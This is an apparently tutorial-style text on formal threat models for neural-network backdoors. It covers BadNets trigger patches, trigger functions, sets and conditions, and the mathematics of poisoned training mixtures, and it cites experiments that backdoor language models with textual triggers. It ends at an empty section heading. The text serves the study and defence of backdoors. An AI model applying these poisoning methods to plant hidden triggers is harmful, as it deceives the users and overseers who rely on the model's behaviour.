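# Formal threat models for backdoor attacks on neural networks

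## What is a backdoor, and what must a threat model of one specify?

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has placed in a neural network. The network classifies ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it outputs the class the attacker chose. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), which compares ten such attacks, uses essentially this definition. The first demonstrations date from 2017, and *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) describes the years since as a cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders.

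A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the defender can see. If it is mathematically precise, people can use it to prove that an attack must succeed or that a defence must fail.

### Classifiers and the data behind them

A classifier is a function that maps each input to one of a fixed set of labels. The input might be a photograph, stored as a list of numbers, and the labels might be "stop sign", "speed limit" and "warning sign". A neural network computes the function in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants (the biases) and applies a fixed non-linear function. The last layer outputs a probability for each label, and the most probable label is the answer. The weights and biases together are the parameters, θ. The number of layers, their widths and the non-linear function make up the architecture, which is fixed before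 training. We write f_θ(x) for the label that the network with parameters θ gives to the input x.

The parameters θ are normally set by a training algorithm, which takes a collection of examples (x, y), each an input with its label, and adjusts θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The algorithm doesn't distinguish patterns that have to do with traffic signs from those that appear in the collection by accident. It may encode in θ any pattern that lowers the loss, including one that an attacker added to the examples.

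Theorists model the examples as independent draws from a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). The clean distribution, P_0, describes labelled examples before any tampering. Users check a trained network on held-out examples from P_0, but this check is informative only about inputs that P_0 produces reasonably often. If stop signs with a yellow square on them almost never occur under P_0, a test on ten thousand clean photographs does not establish how the network classifies such a sign.

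### The BadNets stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) models this case. A user who cannot afford to train a network hands the job to a malicious outside trainer. The user sends the architecture, the trainer sends back parameters, and the user accepts them if their accuracy on a private validation set meets a threshold.

Gu and colleagues tested a backdoor using 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes. To the training set they added copies of images with a yellow square, about as large as a Post-it note, on the sign, and they labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. A network trained without the altered images had an average accuracy of 90.0% on clean images. The backdoored network had 89.3%, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed limits. Small pictures of a bomb or a flower worked slightly better as triggers (94.2% and 93.7%).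 Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the trigger can work on a real sign, but not how often it does.

A related experiment, in which the attacker wanted any wrong label, provides a control for the effect of the sticker alone. The yellow square cut the honestly trained network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored network's accuracy with the square present was 1.3%. The square obstructs the sign a little, but the tampering accounts for nearly all of the effect.

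The averages hide a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow-square backdoor and to 76.3% with the bomb. A user who checked each class separately would have had reason to be suspicious. A threat model therefore has to define what it means for a backdoor not to hurt accuracy.

### The attacker's two goals as probabilities

Let f_clean be the network that training would have produced without tampering, f_bd the backdoored network, and t the target label, the output that the attacker wants. Let τ be the trigger function, which turns an ordinary input into one that carries the trigger. With (x, y) coming from P_0, the attacker wants, for small numbers ε and δ:

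1. Pr[ f_bd(x) = y ] ≥ Pr[ f_clean(x) = y ] − ε
2. Pr[ f_bd(τ(x)) = t, given y ≠ t ] ≥ 1 − δ

The first line describes how well the model keeps its accuracy on clean inputs, and the second describes how reliably it assigns the target label to triggered ones. For the yellow square, ε was about 0.007 and δ about 0.097, if we count only stop signs in the second line, as Gu and colleagues did.

The attack success rate estimates the second probability as the share of triggered test inputs on which the network outputs t. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) computes it on inputs from every class except t. If t were included and there were ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate network that ignores the trigger would score 10%, because it would label the members of t correctly.

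Gu and colleagues stated the goals differently. Their first condition sets a fixed minimum for validation accuracy, without reference to f_clean. This is more realistic for a user, who has no clean network to compare with and so cannot measure the difference ε as a researcher with both networks can. Their second condition requires the wrong output on *every* input that carries the trigger. Their own attack succeeds on only 90.3% of such inputs, which is a good reason to prefer a probability.

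Guo and colleagues call the first goal "stealthiness at test time", and other writers call it imperceptibility. Neither term implies that a human would overlook the trigger, and even a bright yellow square satisfies the goal.

Some attackers have no single target label. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as success, as in the 1.3% experiment. Another variant sends each class to a different wrong class. Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to label each triggered digit as the next one up, which it did on more than 99% of triggered images. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) covers these cases by replacing the target label t with a function from true labels to malicious ones.

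### Neighbouring attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that an untampered network misclassifies it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) used stickers to make an honestly trained sign classifier, 95.7% accurate on its test set, label a stop sign as "Speed Limit 80" in 80% of the stationary test conditions (12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle). The BadNets attack looks the same from the outside, since a stop sign with a sticker on it is again classified as a speed limit. But the adversarial attacker had to compute a sticker that would fool the existing network, whereas Gu and colleagues chose whatever sticker they liked and trained the network to misclassify signs that carried it.

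In the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025), backdoor attacks are the only attacks that require control of both training data and test inputs, while an adversarial example requires control of only the test input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) also distinguishes the two by who can exploit them. Anyone may find a natural adversarial example by chance, but only people who hold a secret key can exploit the backdoors in that work.

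Poisoning that only lowers accuracy is also a different attack. NIST classifies it as a loss of availability because it leaves the victim with a useless network. Gu and colleagues compare their attack with earlier work on collaborative training, where poisoning 10% of the data caused the model to misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. Any validation set that contains the class exposes such an attack, so Condition 1 excludes it.

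Networks trained on unaltered data can also behave as if they had backdoors. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts for most kinds of injected backdoor. These networks have backdoors if the definition considers only behaviour, but not if it requires that somebody altered the training data. Pichler and colleagues use the second definition, so a defender who tests only behaviour will raise false alarms by their standard.

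### The entries in a threat model

Without a formal model, "detected" and "impossible" have no fixed meaning. A defence may catch every trigger that is a small square patch and miss every trigger that is a hat, so whether it succeeds depends on which triggers count. Khaddaj and colleagues call detection without assumptions an ill-defined task. A claim of impossibility also has no clear meaning until it specifies the attackers and observations it covers.

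The first entry in a threat model is the attacker's goal, which consists of the target label or label map and the tolerances ε and δ. The second is the attacker's point of access, on which the formal theories differ most. There are four main points of access.

- **Training data.** The attacker inserts or alters some of the examples, and somebody else trains honestly on the result.
- **The training process.** The attacker also chooses the loss, the settings of the algorithm or its random numbers. An outside trainer can do all of this.
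- **Weights.** The attacker edits the parameters of a trained network.
- **Architecture.** The attacker builds the malicious logic into the layout of the computation. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), such a backdoor survives even if the user discards the weights and retrains on clean data.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks into three groups: those that only poison the data, those that poison the data and interfere with training, and those that modify the model directly without poisoned data. It restricts its theory to the first group, where the training set becomes a mixture of clean and triggered examples. Pichler and colleagues make the same restriction.

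The division is useful but has gaps. An architectural backdoor fits the third group only loosely, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) puts architecture in a separate category alongside data and weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* shows that an attacker can interfere with training by manipulating only the training algorithm's random numbers. This attack does not poison anything, so it fits none of the three groups as worded.

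Data-only attacks make up about half of two published lists. Of the ten attacks in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, five poison data only, four also control training, and one modifies a trained model. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) lists nine prominent attacks, of which five poison data only and four need control of training. Both lists reflect what researchers chose to study, so they aren't evidence of what attackers do. In 2021, Guo and colleagues set aside direct changes to parameters and architecture as inflexible and of limited interest. The original threat model was broader, because Gu and colleagues allowed the trainer to set the returned parameters by hand, although their main experiments used poisoned data.

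### Control over labels

An attacker who can alter the training data may or may not control the labels. In dirty-label poisoning (which Guo and colleagues call "corrupted-label"), the attacker takes examples from other classes, adds the trigger and changes the label to t. The altered stop signs in BadNets are an example. In clean-label poisoning the labels stay correct, so the attacker adds the trigger to examples that already belong to class t.

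In a clean-label example, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to predict "cat". A person who inspected the training set would find only correctly labelled cats in hats. Incorrect labels are much easier to spot, so dirty-label attacks on someone else's training set usually depend on no alert defender checking it, as Guo and colleagues note.

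### What each side can see

White-box access to a model means being able to read its parameters and architecture, while black-box access means only being able to send inputs and observe outputs. The terms cause some confusion because NIST uses them for the attacker's knowledge, which in the white-box case also includes the training data, while Guo and colleagues use them for the defender's access. A complete threat model specifies both the attacker's knowledge and the defender's access.

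The attacker may know little. Corallo and colleagues assume a malicious data supplier who can alter a fraction of the training examples but does not control training or know the victim's architecture or parameters. In BadNets, the attacker trains the network and so knows everything about it, but cannot see the user's validation set.

Defenders differ mainly in whether they have the training data. Wang and colleagues distinguish training-stage defence, where the defender can search the data for suspicious examples, from test-stage defence, where the defender receives a finished model. The second situation is common. Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights. In their benchmark, the defender has the parameters and a small set of clean examples but no triggered ones. Pichler and colleagues also assume the defender has the parameters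 and some clean samples that the attacker cannot access. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, also describes a more limited defender who can only query the model but still has a trusted clean dataset.

A threat model must also specify the defender's task. Deciding whether a model contains a backdoor is a different problem from deciding whether a particular input carries a trigger, and Pichler and colleagues define the two separately.

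These details determine how useful a measurement is. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* scores how visible a backdoor is in the inputs, the internal activations and the parameters, but only one of its metrics can be computed from the weights alone. The others require clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned training samples, which a researcher who planted the backdoor has but someone who has just downloaded the model does not.

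## How is a trigger written down mathematically?

The BadNets attacker put a yellow square on a stop sign. Theorists describe such a trigger in three ways: as a function that adds the square to any image, as a set of images with wrong labels, or as a yes-or-no condition that an image meets when it contains the square. These descriptions are almost equivalent for a square in a fixed position, but they differ more for subtle changes to images and most for text.

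### Trigger functions

Work on images mostly uses the trigger function τ. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write the BadNets version as

τ(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p

Here x is the image, p is a pattern of the same size, m is a mask, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. The original pixel stays where the mask is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. The formula is still in use. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines BadNets with it.

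An image of four pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), might be x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). With m = (0, 0, 0, 1) and p = (0, 0, 0, 1), the attacker turns the last pixel white, which gives the triggered image τ(x) = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 1).

A mask with values between 0 and 1 gives a blend, in which the pattern lies over the whole image like a faint watermark. *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) covers patches and blends with one formula and uses the mask to distinguish them. If m is 0.1 everywhere and p = (1, 0, 1, 0), our image becomes (0.28, 0.72, 0.55, 0.36). *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) shows that a blend of strength α changes each pixel by at most α, because τ(x) − x = α(p − x) and pixel values differ by at most 1.

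The mask needs a size limit. If it were 1 everywhere, τ would replace every image with p, and any image the network already assigns to class t would count as a trigger. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) dismisses this case as uninteresting and restricts the patch's size.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, use additive triggers as their main example. An additive trigger τ(x) = x + η adds the same shift η to every input. With η = (0, 0, 0, 0.3), the last pixel of our image goes from 0.4 to 0.7. If that pixel had started at 0.9, it would end up at 1.2, which is brighter than white, but the theory allows this because its inputs can be any vectors of real numbers.

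Image warps do not fit the mask formula. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) defines τ(x) = W(x, M), where M is a fixed field of small displacements. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly shifted point in the old one, and W interpolates between neighbouring pixels. If two neighbouring pixels have values 0.2 and 0.8, and the first takes its new value from a point a tenth of the way towards the second, it becomes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. A warp adds no pattern, and the size of the change depends on the image. A uniformly grey image stays unchanged, so τ(x) = x and no model can give x its true label and τ(x) a different one.

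An input-specific trigger replaces the fixed pattern p with a pattern g(x) computed from the image. Nguyen and Tran (2020) also require that a pattern made for one image not work on another. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their model gave the target label to 99.32% of images carrying the pattern made for them. It correctly labeled 88.16% of images carrying a pattern made for a different image, compared with 94.65% of clean images. So the requirement holds for most pairs of images, but not for all of them, as the definition requires.

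### What a trigger may change

Manoj and Blum use a consistency requirement to limit how often τ changes an input's true label. Without it, τ could replace a stop sign with a real speed-limit sign, in which case "speed limit" would be the correct answer and there would be no attack. Let h* be the function that gives every input its true label. They call τ fully consistent if h*(τ(x)) = h*(x) for every possible input x, and 1−β consistent if the equality holds with probability 1−β for inputs from the clean distribution.

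The difference is easier to see if each of the four pixels is either black or white and all 16 possible images are equally likely. Suppose the true label is "bright" if at least two of the first three pixels are white, and "dark" otherwise. Painting the fourth pixel white never changes the true label, so τ is fully consistent. Now suppose that all four pixels count, and that two white ones are still enough to make an image bright. Then τ turns (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) from dark to bright. The true label changes for three of the 16 images, so β = 3/16. If the clean distribution never produced those three images, β would be 0 and τ would be 1-consistent, but still not fully consistent.

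Abad and colleagues instead call τ a trigger if the distance between τ(x) and x is at most a small number ε and the network gives τ(x) the target label with high probability. The second condition depends on the network, so the same yellow square is a trigger for a backdoored model but not for a clean one.

The Post-it note on the stop sign can meet one requirement and fail the other. People still read the sign as a stop sign, so the note is consistent. Whether the altered image is close to the original depends on how we measure distance. If we measure the largest change in any single pixel, a note that turns even one black pixel white produces the maximum distance and fails for any useful ε. If we measure the share of pixels that changed, a small note passes. Abad and colleagues leave the choice of distance open, and they concede that there is not always a distance under which a warp is a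 small change. Warps are still hard to see. In Nguyen and Tran's test, warped images fooled human inspectors 38.6% of the time and patched images 8.7%.

A tiny change can also alter the true label. If an image counts as bright when its average pixel value exceeds 0.5, adding 0.02 to every pixel of an image that averages 0.49 makes it bright. Manoj and Blum give a condition that rules this out. If every input from the clean distribution lies at least γ from the boundary between the classes, every shift shorter than γ is 1-consistent. Large shifts can also preserve the true label. When the label depends only on the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels, the attacker can shift the image any distance in any direction that leaves the sum unchanged.

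Consistency seems the more basic requirement, because without it the attacker's label might be correct. Distance matters when triggered inputs must get past a human inspector. But consistency assumes that every input has a true label, and some triggers are images that don't have one.

### Trigger sets

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, define a backdoor as a pair (T, T_L). T is a set of inputs, the trigger set, and T_L is a function that assigns a wrong label to each of them. A network has the backdoor if it meets two conditions for a small ε:

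1. On inputs outside T that have a true label, it gives the wrong answer with probability at most ε.
2. On inputs in T, it departs from T_L with probability at most ε.

The four-pixel trigger function produces such a pair. This example uses the first labelling rule, in which only three pixels count, and the target label "bright". Painting the fourth pixel white maps the 16 images to eight. Four of these are excluded because "bright" is their correct label. That leaves T = {(0,0,0,1), (1,0,0,1), (0,1,0,1), (0,0,1,1)}, and T_L assigns "bright" to each.

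Adi and colleagues paired secret images with odd labels for a benign purpose, as a watermark that identifies stolen networks. The owner trains the network to give those labels, and can later identify a stolen copy because it gives them too. The paper's experiment used 100 abstract images, each assigned a random class. A CIFAR-10 network trained with these images gave the assigned label to all 100 and scored 93.81% on the ordinary test set. A network without the watermark matched 7% of the assigned labels and scored 93.42%.

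These 100 images share no pattern, and nobody made them by altering clean photographs, so they can be listed as a set but not described by a trigger function in the usual sense. They also have no true label, so Adi and colleagues give them a special value, "undefined", which differs from every real label. However, a finite list gives no rule for new inputs, so memorising these 100 images would not teach a network to misread a new stop sign.

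### Trigger conditions

A trigger condition is a rule written as a function V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x counts as triggered and V(x) = 0 otherwise. Mathematically, V carries the same information as the set T of triggered inputs, since T consists of the inputs with V(x) = 1. In practice, though, someone can evaluate V on an input that nobody has listed.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) builds its definitions on V, which it calls the verifier. In one family of conditions, V(x) = 1 if the text contains all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. The case k = 1 is the familiar single trigger word. Other conditions in the experiments concern a sentence's grammatical template, its writing style, or a statistical signature spread over many words. A fixed pattern p makes little sense for these conditions, because two triggered sentences may share no words.

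Every trigger function τ defines a condition V, where V(x) = 1 if x = τ(x′) for some input x′. For the white fourth pixel, V(x) = 1 if x₄ = 1. An input-specific τ could instead set the fourth pixel of a black-and-white image to the opposite of the first. Then V(x) = 1 if x₄ ≠ x₁, so neither a white nor a black fourth pixel is a trigger on its own.

For additive triggers, the construction fails if x′ may be any vector, because every x equals τ(x − η) and so V(x) = 1 for every input. Blended triggers have a milder version of the same problem. With α = 0.1 and a black-and-white pattern, each pixel of a blended image falls in a range of length 0.9, so 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of all four-pixel grey images are blends of some image with the pattern. The induced condition is informative only if x′ must be an input that the clean distribution could plausibly produce. Manoj and Blum's theory of when attacks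 succeed depends on this gap between plausible and possible inputs, through a quantity called memorization capacity.

### Why success needs two error rates

Kaneko counts a backdoor as installed only if two error rates are small:

- ε₁ = Pr[ the model does not give the attacker's output, given V(x) = 1 ]
- ε₀ = Pr[ the model gives the attacker's output, given V(x) = 0 ]

The attack success rate is 1 − ε₁, so it measures only half of the criterion. A model that gives the attacker's output on every input has ε₁ = 0 and a perfect attack success rate, but it also has ε₀ = 1 and implements no trigger condition, because its output doesn't depend on the input.

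A definition in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) has the same gap. Wurm asks whether a fixed set of pixels can be given values that make the network output class j on all permitted inputs. A network that always outputs j meets this condition whatever the values are. The condition describes what a patch must achieve, but a definition of a backdoor also needs a condition on unpatched inputs.

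Kaneko's measurements show that the problem arises in practice. In one experiment, he fine-tuned language models on a condition that they failed to learn. Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's output on 30% of new inputs, whether or not they were triggered, so the rate on triggered inputs alone could be mistaken for a weak backdoor. Models learned the conditions on grammar, style and statistics much better, as these averages over four models show.

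| Trigger condition | Attacker's output when V(x) = 1 | Attacker's output when V(x) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical template | 84% | 12% |
| Writing style | 76% | 18% |
| Statistical signature | 89% | 9% |

A single overall error rate would not show whether the attack works. If one input in a thousand is triggered, a model that never gives the attacker's output is wrong about V only 0.1% of the time, even though the attack always fails.

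High accuracy on clean data does not guarantee a small ε₀ either. Suppose that V requires three rare strings but the model reacts to any one of them. Ordinary text contains none of the three, so a test on clean data would miss the problem. Kaneko therefore includes texts with up to k−1 of the strings among his untriggered examples. Nguyen and Tran do something similar in *WaNet*, where only the attacker's own warp should activate the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the model gave the target label for 99.55% of images with that warp and the correct label for 93.55% of images with random warps. Because ε₀ depends on which untriggered inputs the tester chooses, a threat model has to specify their distribution.

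### What a function and a condition each leave out

A trigger function describes only inputs that someone has altered, whereas a condition also covers unaltered inputs. If a language model's trigger is archaic English, for example, the attacker's τ might be a program that rewrites modern sentences in that style. A seventeenth-century sermon meets the condition "this text is in archaic English" even though the program never rewrote it. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (2023) allows for such cases by defining a trigger as either text that the attacker adds or an existing part of the input. Unaltered inputs that meet the condition are also a problem for the attacker. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that write the hardware language Verilog, notes that triggers must be rare enough that clean inputs do not activate them. In symbols,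 V(x) = 1 must have low probability under P_0.

A condition V applies to one input at a time, so it cannot link a triggered input to the original or require that the trigger leave the meaning unchanged. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* relies on such a requirement. It hypothesizes that in most attacks on Verilog models the trigger sits in the non-functional part of the request, so inserting it doesn't change what the circuit has to do. This is Manoj and Blum's consistency, with the circuit's function in place of the true label, and it compares a prompt x with its altered version τ(x). The "dynamic" targets in the source-code survey also depend on the original prompt, because the malicious output is a slightly modified version of what the model would have written for that prompt.

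A trigger function τ also defines a distribution of triggered inputs, which we get by drawing x from the clean distribution and applying τ. The condition "all three strings are present" gives no such distribution, because a news article with the strings at the end and a text containing only the strings both satisfy it, and it doesn't specify how often each occurs.

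## How does a poisoned training set become a mixture of two distributions?

Once the attacker has chosen a trigger function, a target label and a poisoning rate, we can write down the distribution of the whole poisoned training set.

### One coin toss per example

In the standard model, each training example arises in three steps:

1. Draw a labelled example (x, y) from the clean distribution P_0.
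2. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability γ, the poisoning rate.
3. On heads, replace (x, y) with (τ(x), t), the triggered input with the target label. On tails, keep (x, y).

The examples that come up heads follow the trigger distribution P_b. For any set A of labelled examples,

P_b(A) = P_0( all (x, y) for which (τ(x), t) lies in A )

P_b is the image of P_0 under the map that sends (x, y) to (τ(x), t). The probability of a triggered example under P_b is the total probability under P_0 of the clean examples that the map turns into it.

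The examples that come up tails still follow P_0. The chance that a finished example lies in A is therefore γP_b(A) + (1−γ)P_0(A). This holds for every A, so

P_1 = γP_b + (1−γ)P_0

P_1 is the poisoned mixture, and every example drawn from it is either wholly clean or wholly triggered. The draws and coin tosses are independent, so the training set consists of independent samples from P_1.

In the earlier example of black-and-white four-pixel images, all 16 images are equally likely, and the label is "bright" if at least two of the first three pixels are white. The attacker paints the fourth pixel white and uses the target label "bright". The clean images (0,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,1) both become (0,0,0,1), so P_b gives that image probability 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. With γ = 0.05, (0,0,0,1) appears in the training data with the attacker's label "bright" at a rate of 0.05/8, or about 0.006, and with the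 correct label "dark" at a rate of 0.95/16, or about 0.059. A learner that picks the more frequent label for each image will still answer "dark", so the attack fails.

The attack fails because half of all clean images have a white fourth pixel. If only 1% of them did, the correct label would appear on (0,0,0,1) at a rate of about 0.001, and the attacker's label would be more common there.

### Two published versions

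Wang and colleagues define the mixture for an additive trigger η and the target label 0. If Z is the result of the coin toss, with Z = 1 for heads, the poisoned example is

x̃ = x + η·1[Z = 1],  ỹ = y·1[Z = 0]

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the coin lands heads, the attacker adds η to the input and multiplies the label by zero, which gives the target label. Otherwise, the input and label stay the same.

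Pichler and colleagues start from the mixture itself and allow P_b to be almost any distribution of labelled examples, whether or not it comes from a trigger function. The 100 abstract images that Adi and colleagues used as a watermark have no trigger function, but they fit this version if P_b picks one of the 100 at random together with its assigned label. A condition such as "all three strings are present" also fits, once somebody specifies how often each triggered text occurs. In their own example, Pichler and colleagues shift the inputs of two classes in opposite directions and swap the labels, so there is no single target label.

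| Quantity | Common notation | Wang and colleagues | Pichler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled example | (x, y) | (X, Y) | X (label included) |
| Clean distribution | P_0 | μ^cl | P_0 |
| Trigger distribution | P_b | μ^bd | P_b |
| Poisoned mixture | P_1 | μ^poi | P_1 |
| Poisoning rate | γ | ρ | γ |
| Trigger function | τ(x) | x + η | optional |
| Target label | t | 0 | part of P_b |

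### The best possible predictor on poisoned data

A learner trained only on poisoned data can at best learn how labels depend on inputs under P_1. With two classes, 0 and 1, let f_0(x) be the probability that a clean example with input x has label 1, and let f_1(x) be the same probability for the poisoned data. Predicting 1 whenever f_1(x) exceeds one half minimizes errors on P_1. A real network only approximates f_1, and the risk bounds of Wang and colleagues account for the difference.

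We can compute f_1 from the input densities p_0 and p_b, which describe how thickly clean and triggered inputs cluster around each point. Let the target label be 0. Every triggered example then has label 0, so any example with label 1 must be clean. At x, the examples with label 1 have density (1−γ)p_0(x)f_0(x), and all examples together have density (1−γ)p_0(x) + γp_b(x). Dividing the first by the second gives

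f_1(x) = (1−γ)p_0(x)f_0(x) / [(1−γ)p_0(x) + γp_b(x)]

Wang and colleagues reach the same formula in their proofs. It is easier to read if we write q(x) for the probability that a training example with input x is poisoned:

q(x) = γp_b(x) / [(1−γ)p_0(x) + γp_b(x)],  f_1(x) = (1 − q(x))·f_0(x)

The predictions hardly change where clean inputs greatly outnumber triggered ones, because q is close to 0. Where triggered inputs dominate, q is close to 1 and the best prediction is the one the attacker chose. Even a tiny γ is enough for triggered inputs to dominate at points where clean data almost never fall.

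With more than two classes, poisoning multiplies every label's probability at x by 1 − q(x), then adds q(x) to the probability of t. If the triggered examples at x have varying labels, f_1(x) becomes (1 − q(x))f_0(x) + q(x)f_b(x), where f_b(x) is the probability of label 1 among those examples.

The formula has no value at points where both densities are zero. No training data fall there, so the network's output depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) studies the extreme case of a single poisoned example. The best predictors for clean and poisoned data then differ only at that example, so they have the same expected error on clean data. If the attack works on other triggered inputs, the learning algorithm must have generalised from that one example, and we cannot predict from f_1 whether it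 will.

### A worked example in the plane

Suppose the clean inputs are points in the plane, half from class 0 and half from class 1. Each class is normally distributed with variance 1 in each direction, with class 0 centered at (−2, 0) and class 1 at (2, 0). The attacker poisons at rate γ = 0.05 with target label 0, and the trigger (0, η) moves a point up by η.

The trigger carries the centre of class 1 to the point (2, η). Clean points of class 1 are thinner there than at their centre by a factor of e^(−η²/2), while triggered points are exactly as dense there as clean points are at (2, 0). Class 0 is four units away, which makes its density smaller than that of class 1 by a factor of about 0.0003, so we can ignore it. This leaves

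f_1(2, η) ≈ 0.95·e^(−η²/2) / [0.95·e^(−η²/2) + 0.05] = 19 / (19 + e^(η²/2))

For η = 1 this is 19/20.65, or about 0.92, so the best predictor still assigns the triggered point to class 1. For η = 4 it is 19/3000, or about 0.006, and the backdoor works. The prediction crosses one half when e^(η²/2) = 19, at η = √(2 ln 19), or about 2.43.

At the clean point (2, 0) the densities change places:

f_1(2, 0) ≈ 19 / (19 + e^(−η²/2))

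This never falls below 0.95, so the attacker's 5% cannot outweigh the clean data at the clean point. A longer trigger raises the value, because fewer triggered points fall near that point.

Inputs scatter around these centres, so the last two columns of the table give the shares for all of class 1, assuming the classifier follows f_1 exactly.

| η | f_1 at the triggered point (2, η) | f_1 at the clean point (2, 0) | Triggered class-1 inputs labelled 0 | Clean class-1 inputs labelled 1 |
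|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.969 | 3% | 97.5% |
| 2.43 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 52% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.9996 | 90% | 97.4% |

Without poisoning, the best classifier labels 97.7% of clean class-1 inputs correctly. The strong trigger lowers this accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and the medium one lowers it more because it changes the classifier's label in a region where clean points are still fairly common.

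For other poisoning rates γ, the crossing point is √(2 ln((1−γ)/γ)), which rises to 3.03 at γ = 1% and 3.72 at γ = 0.1%. Reducing the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.1% therefore requires a trigger only about one and a half times as long.

### What a 5% poisoning rate can mean

Wang and colleagues apply the coin toss to every example, including those already in the target class. In the worked example, half of the poisoned points come from class 0, the target class, so their labels are correct. These points have almost no influence at (2, η).

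Other theorists poison only the non-target class. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) uses three normally distributed clusters, with weights (1−π)/2 for the clean non-target class, 1/2 for the target class and π/2 for the poisoned points. Here π is the poisoned share of the non-target class, so π = 5% means 2.5% of the training set is poisoned. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) also poisons only the non-target class, but its rate φ is a share of the full training set. Manoj and Blum add triggered copies of non-target examples to the clean set and leave the originals in place.

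We compare these schemes by applying each to the worked example at a nominal rate of 5%. The last row shows a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds triggered class-0 points with their correct label.

| Scheme | Poisoned examples per 1,000 | η at which (2, η) changes label |
|---|---|---|
| Replace 5% of all examples, from both classes | 50 on average | 2.43 |
| Replace 5% of class 1 | 25 | 2.43 |
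| Replace class-1 examples amounting to 5% of the set | 50 | 2.10 |
| Add triggered class-1 examples until they are 5% of the set | 50 | 2.12 |
| Add triggered class-0 examples until they are 5% of the set | 50 | 4.53 |

The first two schemes have the same threshold because both replace 5% of class 1, even though one uses twice as many poisoned examples. The clean-label attack needs a much longer trigger because its poisoned points cluster around (−2, η), four units from where the attacker needs them.

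Replacing examples from one class also breaks the formula for P_1. If the attacker replaces 50 of the 500 class-1 examples, the remaining clean data has 500 examples of class 0 and 450 of class 1, so it no longer follows P_0. If the attacker instead adds m examples to n clean ones, the mixture formula holds with γ = m/(n+m), and P_b is the image of the non-target class alone. Papers do not always distinguish adding from replacing. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who adds poisoned data to the clean set, but in their formal definition the attacker replaces clean data.

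The mixture also makes the number of poisoned examples random. At γ = 0.05, a training set of 1,000 contains 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. This variation hardly matters for large sets, but a set of 100 examples at γ = 0.01 has a 37% chance of containing no poisoned examples. An attacker who inserts exactly 50 examples removes the variation, but the training examples are then not quite independent, because each poisoned example makes the others less likely to be poisoned. Pichler and colleagues call γ a fraction in one place and a probability in another, but their proofs use independent draws.

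If the number of poisoned points is fixed instead of the rate, the required η grows with the amount of clean data. Fifty triggered class-1 points added to 950 clean ones need η = 2.12, but the same fifty added to a million need η = 4.29. Manoj and Blum prove that an attack can succeed even when the poisoned share is vanishingly small, as long as there are enough poisoned examples in absolute terms. This is compatible with the example because their trigger moves inputs along a direction in which clean data never vary, so p_0 is zero at the triggered points and f_1 gives the attacker's label for any γ above zero. In the plane, the normal density is positive everywhere, so the clean data always count somewhat against the attacker's label.

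### Huber contamination and hand-picked examples

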